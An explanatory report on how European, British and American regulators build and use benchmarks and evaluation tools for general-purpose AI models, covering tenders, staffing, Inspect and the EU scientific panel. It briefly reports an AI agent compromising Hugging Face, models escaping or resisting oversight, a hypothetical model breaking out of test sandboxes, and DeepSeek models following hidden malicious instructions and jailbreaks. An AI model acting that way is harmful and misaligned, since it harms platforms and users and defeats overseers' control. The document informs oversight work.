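# Technical benchmarks and evaluation tools for regulators of general-purpose AI models: who builds them and how they are used in enforcement

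## What the regulator has to decide and what a test can tell it

A regulator of general-purpose AI models needs to know what those models can do. Nobody can tell this from a model's code or a description of its training, so evaluators give the model tasks and score the results. Technical benchmarks and evaluation tools are the task sets, scoring programs, simulated computer networks and reporting forms they use. In the European Union, the results can now carry legal weight. The EU's AI Act puts special duties on the companies behind the most capable models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with orders and fines.

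### Models, providers and systemic risk

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for the products built on them. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A chatbot or CV-sorting tool that runs on such a model is an AI system. The rules for systems are stricter for uses that the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as high-risk, including hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring.

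The provider is the company or public body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The duties apply wherever the provider has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so they bind OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco as well as Mistral in Paris.

Some general-purpose models fall into a stricter class, models "with systemic risk". A systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale down the value chain, from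 one model into the many products that depend on it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, an autonomous model that escapes its operators' control, and disinformation or harmful discrimination on a large scale.

This wording makes tests hard to design, partly because the standard changes as models improve. A score that put a model among the most advanced in 2025 may be unremarkable by the end of 2026, so no fixed pass mark stays right for long. Capability is also only one factor. According to the same Commission document, some models short of the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, or through scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and lets it work in steps. In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission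 adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as one with systemic risk. A test can measure tool use but not how many people will use the model.

### Benchmarks, evaluations and elicitation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes it possible to compare models. An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations include benchmarks, red-teaming (in which specialists try to make the model misbehave), and tests in simulated environments such as a mock company network.

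A typical cybersecurity test item follows the format of a hacking contest. The model gets a command line on an isolated machine and the address of a practice web server with a known flaw. It is told to find and submit the "flag", a random string of characters stored in a file on that server. A short program awards one point for an exact match and zero otherwise, and the benchmark score is the share of such tasks that the model solves. Many questions can't be scored by exact match. If the task is to spot what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, the answer is a paragraph of prose, and a human expert or another model has to grade it against a list of criteria, which makes the grade easier to dispute.

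Elicitation is the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It can change a result completely. Suppose a model captures the flag in one run out of ten. A tester who runs the task once will most likely record a failure. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.1, that is about 65% for ten runs and 88% for twenty. An attacker who can leave the program running overnight can make many attempts. A regulator therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether the model can't do the task or the testers didn't try hard enough to make it succeed. A high score is better evidence of ability, provided that the answers weren't in the model's training data.

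### The institutions and the timetable

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Act treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission, so the two names often mean the same decision-maker. The office is small for the job, with 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that had urged the Commission to use its new powers with resolve, counted only about 35 people working on enforcement and concluded that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

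In 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Recital 151*, the panel is meant to support the AI Office in monitoring general-purpose models, and member states can also ask its experts for help with their own enforcement. National market surveillance authorities check whether products already on sale comply with the law. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these authorities deal with AI systems, while the AI Office deals directly with the underlying models.

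The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code through which providers can show that they meet their duties under the Act. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Soares reports that X signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta signed nothing. Providers that haven't signed still have the same duties and must show in some other way that they comply.

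Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most advanced models must, for instance, notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. For the first year the Commission could not punish a breach. It instead discussed with providers how they assess and address risks, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests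 covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. While the package was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect the Act's powers over general-purpose models.

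### Four decisions

A test result can help the AI Office with four decisions about a model:

1. whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk class;
2. whether its provider did the testing and risk reduction that the law requires;
3. whether the model poses a risk now;
4. whether a fix that the regulator ordered has worked.

To classify a model, the regulator compares it with the most advanced models. It must run the same tests in the same way on several models, with enough elicitation that a weak result indicates a weak model. The legal rule also takes into account the computing power used in training. According to a recital of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. It is doubtful that current benchmarks meet this standard. *Can independent AI auditors keep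 up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Compliance depends on the provider's conduct, and most of the evidence is documents recording which tests the company ran and when, what it found, and what it did next. A model's score alone is weak evidence of compliance, because how dangerous a model is does not show how diligent its provider was. The regulator can still use its own tests to check the company's results. If the AI Office repeats a company's evaluation and gets a far higher score with modest extra effort, the company probably did a poor job of eliciting the model's capabilities, and its reported score is less reassuring than it seemed.

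To judge present risk, the regulator has to examine the model as people can use it, with its safeguards on and its tools connected, and allow for users who may try to get round those safeguards. Incidents are as much evidence of risk as benchmark scores are. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers, in what OpenAI called an unprecedented security incident. When a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents at a briefing that September, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The regulator should not take that step on a benchmark score alone, nor should it wait for a score if the harm is already happening.

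A regulator can check a fix by running the same test before and after it and keeping everything else the same. But a provider may patch the exact prompts in the test and leave the underlying weakness alone, so the second round also needs new items that the provider hasn't seen.

A score that is useful for one of these decisions can be useless for another. Suppose a model is tested on 100 hacking tasks. With its safeguards switched off, it solves 60. The public version, which has a filter that blocks suspicious requests, solves 40. The AI Office decides this is too many and orders a better filter. With the new filter, the public version solves 5, while the version without safeguards still solves 60.

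The figure to use for classification is 60, because it measures the model's capability. It doesn't show whether the fix works, since it would be 60 whether the new filter was excellent or didn't exist. The 5 is good evidence that the filter stops the attacks in this benchmark, but a regulator who used it to classify the model would greatly underestimate the model's hacking ability, which would be available to anyone who found a way past the filter. Neither figure shows whether the provider ran any tests before release.

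Real testing programmes face the same choice. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* describes a deal under which US government testers receive models with safeguards reduced or disabled, to probe for capabilities relevant to national security. This is a sensible way to find out what a model could do if misused, but it gives much less information about how well the version on sale is protected.

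### Binding decisions in Europe, agreements in Britain and America

The EU matters most for this subject because a test result there can lead to enforcement. The Commission can demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It describes compliance dialogues as its first tool of choice and keeps these powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Much European testing will therefore also happen by cooperation, though providers know the Commission can use its powers if cooperation fails.

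Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, started in 2023 without legal power to make companies hand them over, and has worked through agreements with developers. The US testing body, part of the Commerce Department, had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI by May 2026, as Gold reported for CNN, though it deleted its announcement of the newest ones within days at the White House's request. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

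Presidential order 14409, of June 2026, added a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities. Participation is voluntary. Developers who take part give the government access to any model above a secret threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. In September six companies signed a joint commitment on independent audits and internal controls, under what Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* called a self-regulatory framework. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI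 labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

One large exception to this agreement came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, go further and write that a licensing regime for advanced models would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The word "voluntary" therefore understates the pressure on American companies. The contrast with Europe is narrower but still holds, because the June order used export law against a single company, whereas the AI Act gives a regulator standing powers over every provider, under published rules.

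That could change under three bills now before Congress or in draft. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation regime and give the government power to block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

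## Who builds the evaluation tools

To test whether a model could help someone make a virus more dangerous, a regulator needs virologists to write the questions, engineers who can get the best out of the model, and enough computing power to run each question many times. The AI Office has a little of all this in house. For the rest, it can turn to the Commission's research centre, paid contractors, other governments' institutes, academics, or the companies whose models it regulates. The table roughly compares these six options.

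| Builder | Expertise | Independence from providers | Secrecy | Cost to the regulator | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | Good general knowledge of models, few subject specialists | High | High | Permanent salaries | Quick once the staff are in place |
| Public research centre | Strong in measurement | High | High | Shared with other research | Moderate |
| Contractors | Deep in one subject | Depends on their other clients | Depends on the contract | Known in advance | Months to sign a contract, then quicker |
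| Other governments' institutes | Deep, with early access to many models | High, but their governments have interests of their own | High, sometimes too high to share results | Low | Quick if the other government agrees |
| Academics | Broad, strong on new methods | Usually high | Low, because they publish | Low | Slow |
| Providers | Best knowledge of their own models | None | None towards the provider | Very low | Quickest |

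The builders of evaluation tools who know most about advanced models tend to be the least independent of the companies that make them, because people learn to test such models mainly by working at or with those companies.

### The AI Office's own staff

The office's AI safety unit is responsible for designing tests. It had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By late September, the *New York Times* was reporting about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

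The European Commission hopes to hire about 40 more contract staff for enforcement during 2027. Its call for candidates, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), gives technology specialists the job of developing benchmarks and running evaluations, but they would also investigate possible infringements, monitor the market and deal with companies. Some of the 40 will be lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so fewer than 40 will build tests. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described an expansion by 38 people as already under way when enforcement began. If that is the same expansion, the report was premature, since the Commission was still taking applications in September.

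Candidates must be EU citizens. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, so this requirement rules out many experienced people. The first contract lasts only a year, with extensions up to six. Pay is also a problem. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the Act, warned in 2025 that member states were losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies. Zenner was talking about national regulators, but the AI Office recruits from the same pool.

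The two most senior technical posts also stayed empty for a long time. The safety unit had no head from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, got the job (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The office also wanted a lead scientific adviser to focus on testing and evaluating general-purpose models, according to a job advertisement reported by Euronews (2025). The Commission found nobody suitable inside the EU institutions and opened the search to outsiders (MLex, *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*), but the post was still vacant in December 2025.

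Alessandro Abate, professor of verification and control at Oxford, is now Lead Scientific Advisor at the EU's AI Office. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced the appointment as the EU began enforcing key parts of the AI Act. Researchers in Abate's field try to prove mathematically that a system with random behaviour will stay within set limits. That is a stricter standard than a benchmark score, which only samples a model's behaviour.

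These gaps mattered because the office drew up its main tender for evaluation tools in 2025, when it had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser. A regulator that buys tests needs staff who can specify what they want and recognise poor work. It also needs to be able to rerun a contractor's test itself, particularly if a fine might depend on the result.

### The Joint Research Centre and a planned EU evaluation body

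The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's in-house science service. Its researchers have no AI companies as clients, and they can handle confidential material under the Commission's own rules. According to the European Commission (2025), the centre also ran a pool of outside experts from around the world between September 2024 and June 2025, and their six reports on classifying models informed the Commission's guidelines. The pool let the Commission use specialists for a few months without hiring them.

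Researchers from the centre and the AI Office have also written a joint paper on how much testing is proportionate. The European Commission describes a trade-off in which some evaluations reveal more about a risk but require more time, data, computing power or access to sensitive systems. For a small regulator, this trade-off affects its own budget as well as the burden on companies.

The centre and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, are due to set up a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026. The platform will be of limited use for enforcement because, according to the action plan, it is meant to help hospitals, power companies and public authorities find out how well AI can defend their systems, not to check whether models comply with the AI Act.

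A second project in the plan is closer to what the AI Office needs. The Commission will invite bids to set up an EU evaluation capacity that must cover cybersecurity, and expects it to be operational in 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It would give the AI Office a European option for outside testing, but it would also evaluate models for providers, to help them comply with the Act and the Code of Practice. The AI Office could then ask the same body whether its own testing for a provider was good enough, a question it would find hard to answer frankly. The Commission could avoid this by giving one of these two jobs to another body.

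### The €9.08 million tender

In 2025 the AI Office sought contractors to supply most of what it lacked. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. The notice does not name the winning bidders, so the names below come from the contractors' own announcements.

1. **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety research organisation, leads a consortium with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors.
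2. **Cyber offence.**
3. **Loss of control**, meaning models that escape or resist human oversight.
4. **Harmful manipulation.** FAR.AI is a subcontractor for red-teaming.
5. **Sociotechnical risks**, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, works with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford.
6. **An agentic evaluation interface**: software, cloud support and a method for testing models that act in many steps with tools.

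The announcements do not identify who won lots 2, 3 and 6, or who leads lot 4. This is a significant gap in public knowledge because cyber offence and loss of control are the two risks behind the Hugging Face incident.

The five risk lots involve similar work. Each contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to model the risk. For biological risk, participants might list who would try to make a pathogen, which steps would stop them today, and which of those steps a model could help with. From this they produce scenarios and the capability thresholds at which the office should become concerned. The contractor then builds new tests that only the Commission will hold and fits existing public tests into the same framework ("onboarding" in the notice). The contractor also writes a reference procedure and a reporting template, briefs the office regularly on new models and incidents, and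 carries out complex evaluations on request.

Those complex evaluations include red-teaming and uplift studies. In an uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with a model's help and another group attempts it without, and researchers measure how much better the first group does. This shows more directly than a benchmark how much the model helps people, but it takes longer and costs more because researchers have to recruit participants.

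For its share of lot 1, SecureBio will supply ready-made tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones where existing tests leave gaps, and measure how human experts do on the same questions (SecureBio, 2026). The human baseline matters because a score that looks low can still be higher than the experts' score. When the Virology Capabilities Test came out in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model got about 44% of the questions right, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities.

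The budget for all this is small, at €9.08 million for the whole tender, according to the Future of Life Institute. That is an average of about €1.51 million per lot. Lot 1 runs for three years, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), and Technopolis Group expects its project to run from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Over three years, the average lot has about €504,000 a year. If lot 1 had that budget and its six organisations shared it equally, each would get €84,000 a year, perhaps enough for one specialist. The real division is probably uneven, but even a lot with twice the average budget would pay for only a small team. One large uplift study could use up much of a year's budget.

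The tender was also slow by the standards of the field. Bids were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), and Technopolis held its first meeting with the Commission more than four months later, in January. Britain's AI Security Institute has found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the cyber abilities of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. An ability that only one company could offer may therefore become available to everyone in the time it takes to choose a contractor. Now that the contracts exist, the on-request part should let the AI Office react faster.

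### Contractors who also test for the companies

Some of these contractors work for companies that the AI Office regulates. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (the safety report it published with the model in August 2025) described biological evaluations by SecureBio and attempts by FAR.AI to break through the model's safeguards.

This doesn't show that either organisation favours OpenAI, and both probably do better work for the Commission because they have seen such models up close. But a tester who hopes for another contract from a company has a reason to test its models leniently. Secrecy is also a problem, because someone who has written private questions for the Commission can't forget them when a provider later asks for help preparing a model.

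A conflict of interest can also favour the regulator. SaferAI, a partner in lot 1, was one of the organisations that had publicly urged the Commission to enforce the Act firmly. A provider facing a fine could argue that a campaigner for strict enforcement had helped set the threshold its model crossed. Technopolis helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice and is now designing what it calls a technical compliance toolkit. That experience is useful, but Technopolis may be slow to notice faults in rules it helped prepare.

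A ban on contractors with such ties would probably leave the AI Office with too few bidders. The office could instead require every contractor to list its provider clients and its public positions on enforcement, and bar anyone who has recently worked for a provider from testing that provider's models. The office has looked at a related problem in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

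The small number of suppliers also makes it more likely that governments and companies will use the same tests. SecureBio won a contract from the US government's testing centre before it won the European one. If the US government, the EU and the companies all use the same virology test, their results are easy to compare, but a mistake in its answer key would distort all their results.

### Britain's AI Security Institute and Inspect

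Britain instead began by building a large team inside government. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That is more than twice the size of the AI Office's whole safety unit, although the institute has no enforcement duties. The institute also says it has priority access to top models.

Its best-known tool is Inspect, a free, open-source program for running evaluations, which it released in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the questions or tasks and, where possible, the right answers. The solver sets out how the model may approach each task, for example by answering at once or by working through it with a command line and a web browser for up to 50 steps. The scorer marks the result, using either a simple rule or another model. Inspect can run a model's commands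 inside a sealed-off container, so that a hacking test doesn't touch real machines, and it keeps a log of every message and action.

A tester can run the same evaluation on a model from a different company by changing one setting. This helps a regulator compare models, because differences between scores are less likely to come from differences in the testing software. The log also helps if a provider disputes a result, because both sides can read what the model did at each step and see whether it failed at the task or ran into a broken tool.

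A government can publish its evaluation software and keep the test questions on a private server. The EU's lot 6 partly overlaps with Inspect, the British software, and the AI Office would save money if its contractor built on Inspect rather than starting again.

Like the AI Office, the institute buys in subject expertise. *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (August 2024), a contract notice from its parent ministry, DSIT, offered an estimated £950,000 for 12 months of work on a chemistry and biology evaluation suite, with a possible six-month extension. The supplier would help with uplift studies, with tests of whether models comply with harmful requests, and with checks that models used to grade written answers agree with human experts. The estimate was roughly twice the average annual budget of an EU lot, and the work didn't cover radiological or nuclear risks.

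Two months later the institute also paid for an evaluation fund. It already had its own evaluations and wanted to add many more by buying programs from outside. Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's contracts website, lists a £2.3 million contract to administer the fund, which ran for a little over five months. A fund that takes ready-made tests from many suppliers can work faster than a three-year contract with one consortium. But the tests may not fit together, so the institute has to decide which of them measure the same thing.

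The AI Office can learn from the British tests, but it can't simply use the results as evidence. The institute's access depends on the companies' cooperation. It recently expanded a research partnership with Google DeepMind, one of the developers whose models it studies. A company that volunteers a model may object if a foreign regulator uses the findings to fine it. Methods are easier to share than results. In July 2025 the AI Office was one of three members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that ran the agentic cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

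### The US centre and its evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025 the American centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and the centre had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. The centre didn't need an agreement with DeepSeek because the company had released the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

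In a test of models working as agents, DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it was handling. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

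The work was useful because the centre ran rival models through the same tests and published enough detail for others to challenge its findings. The centre's independence was less certain, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Bias alone is unlikely to explain gaps as wide as 94% against 8%, but a European regulator should repeat the tests before acting on the results.

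It can no longer count on more such reports, because the centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Critics of the centre's informal reporting line to the White House fear that the government could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. One director of the centre lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director.

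Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The EU tender comes to about €3 million a year, in addition to the AI Office's staff costs.

The US government is still paying for new tests. In September 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent, ordered a year's work on cybersecurity tasks for frontier models from the company Analygence, for up to $2,095,338, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. That maximum is more than three times the average yearly budget of an EU lot, and it covers one type of risk. In March 2026 the centre also began working with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, on ways to test AI before agencies use it. The GSA says the aim is to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. Such tests are more likely to show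 whether a model is reliable enough for office work than whether it could help build a weapon.

### Academics and providers

Academics developed many of the methods that others use, and most of them have no stake in whether a particular model passes. The EU pays for some of this work through Horizon Europe, its research programme. A 2025 call for proposals, reproduced by Ideal-ist, covers new ways to evaluate the capabilities and risks of general-purpose models, partly to support the AI Office. Grant-funded research produces tests slowly, and academics are a poor source of secret questions because they need to publish. They are better placed to find out whether a type of test works before a regulator pays a contractor to build a private version.

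Providers can test a model before anyone else has seen it, with its safeguards off and with engineers who know how to elicit its full ability, and the regulator pays almost nothing. Some also publish their test protocols for others to reuse. But a provider chooses what to measure, when to stop testing, and what result counts as safe. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules using definitions it has little control over, because compliance and even the word "frontier" still partly depend on providers' own criteria. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would make them visible without requiring companies to make particular ones.

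That would help the AI Office read a provider's report, but someone still has to check whether the provider's choices were reasonable. A company could disclose that it stopped after three attempts at each task when a determined attacker would make hundreds. The AI Office needs its own tests to find out how much difference that makes. The risk models and thresholds in the tender are therefore at least as valuable as the new questions, because they let the office start from its own view of what is dangerous.

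### Public tests and private tests

When a benchmark is public, researchers can find errors in the questions, providers can check their models before release, and several governments can compare results. Companies also get fair notice of what the regulator will measure. But public questions end up in training data, sometimes by accident, and a company can also train a model on similar questions until the score is a poor measure of its wider ability. Some questions are also too dangerous to publish, because a good test of whether a model can plan a biological attack may contain part of the plan.

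The tender requires both public and private tests, which are most informative when compared. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 public tasks but only 55 of 100 new private tasks of the same type and difficulty. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is the square root of (0.8 × 0.2)/100 + (0.55 × 0.45)/100, or about 6.4 percentage points. The 25-point gap is nearly four times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The model has probably seen the public tasks or had training aimed at them. This inference holds only if the two sets are equally hard, which the test builders should check on people or on models that can't have seen either set.

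Private test questions are hard to keep secret from providers. If the AI Office sends its questions to a model running on a provider's servers, the provider receives them all and may store them. The office can ask the provider to promise to delete the records, or run the model on machines that the provider can't inspect. It can also replace questions after a few uses, but paying for new ones is difficult on €504,000 a year per lot.

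Keeping test questions secret also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders can't report errors in the answer key of a test they have never seen, and a provider can't properly contest a score without knowing the questions. Independent reviewers bound by confidentiality, perhaps members of the scientific panel, could check the questions before the test is used.

The AI Office would probably do best to publish the method, the scoring rules and a set of sample questions, and keep the actual test questions private until it retires them. It could then release the retired questions, except the dangerous ones, so that researchers can check past results for mistakes. Providers would know what kind of ability the office was measuring but couldn't train on the exact test.

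## How independent experts advise the regulator

Besides the contractors it pays to build tests, the AI Office has a standing group of outside advisers, the scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, the AI Act gives the panel four main tasks for general-purpose models:

- to warn the AI Office when a model may pose a systemic risk at EU level;
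- to help develop methods for evaluating models, including benchmarks;
- to advise on which models belong in the systemic-risk class, and on how to classify other models and systems;
- to help develop other tools and templates.

The panel also helps national authorities on request, but it can't make enforcement decisions. Its strongest formal power is to issue a qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a particular model. The AI Office must deal with each alert within two weeks.

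### Selection and terms

The Commission invited applications for the scientific panel in June 2025, and hundreds of people applied, according to Zenner's *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight fields. These fields include red-teaming, uplift studies, cyberattacks, biological weapons and ways of measuring the computing power used in training.

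The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's detailed rules. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those 30 countries should have between one and three members, so one from each would fill half the seats. Zenner doubted that every small country could supply an expert on the newest models. The Commission may leave a country out if that country has no qualified candidate or if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise, and Zenner urged the Commission to use that exception.

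On the expert panel's membership list, which the European Commission last updated on 5 November 2026, 49 of the 60 members are nationals of EU countries, Iceland or Norway, one more than the minimum. Every EU member state has at least one national on the panel. Nationality is a poor guide to where members work, though. According to the University of Cambridge, three members belong to its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and two more used to. The three current ones are listed as Irish, Italian and Spanish.

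Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The members recommend candidates for both posts by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. All members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Qualified applicants who were not selected go on a reserve list in case a member leaves.

The Commission had planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models from August 2025 until its own full powers began a year later, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025). But it did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so the panel could not send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

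### How a request becomes an opinion

The AI Office can ask the panel for an opinion on, for example, whether a contractor's new cyberattack benchmark is good enough to use. The Commission, after consulting the chair, can then appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. In choosing them, it considers expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and security concerns. Panel members can put themselves forward.

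The three experts studying the benchmark may want evidence from outsiders, such as companies or academic testers. If at least three panel members ask for a hearing, the chair can have the secretariat organise one, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. The panel votes on the finished opinion under its own rules of procedure. These must include a silence procedure, under which a text normally passes unless somebody objects. The secretariat then publishes the opinion, leaving out anything that would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

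The Commission pays the rapporteur and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members may also start work on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no pay for that.

These rules protect the panel from the companies better than they protect it from the Commission. By law, members may not take instructions from anyone. But the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre jointly run the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and has to agree to the rules of procedure. The Commission also chooses the rapporteur who drafts each opinion. If it wanted a convenient answer, it could pick a sympathetic rapporteur or not ask the question, without pressuring anyone.

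Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, was still on the panel's membership list in November. Unless the list was out of date, he was working for the regulator while serving as one of its independent advisers. The explicit ban on outside employment wouldn't rule this out, because it covers jobs with AI providers but not jobs with the Commission.

### The qualified alert, step by step

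The panel can issue an alert without a request. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the legal conditions for the systemic-risk class. Suspicion is a fairly low standard, so a run of incidents might be enough, or a surprisingly high benchmark score for a model that its provider had never reported to the Commission.

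Say a panel member finds signs that a model already on sale can break out of the sealed-off environments that companies use for testing. The procedure would go like this:

1. The member starts to prepare an alert, alone or with colleagues. The rules give this right only to panel members, so a national authority, a rival company or a campaigner with evidence would have to interest a member in it.
2. If the case depends on the provider's internal documents, the panel can ask the AI Office to obtain them. Only a rapporteur can make this request, so a member who has begun alone needs the Commission's secretariat to appoint one first. At least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must authorise the request. It has to show that the work can't go ahead without the documents and that the panel wants no more than it needs.
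3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide, and must take account of trade secrets. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents from the provider. The rapporteur and contributors may read them for a limited time, once the rapporteur has explained how they will keep them safe. If the AI Office refuses, it has to tell the panel why.
4. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 out of 60.
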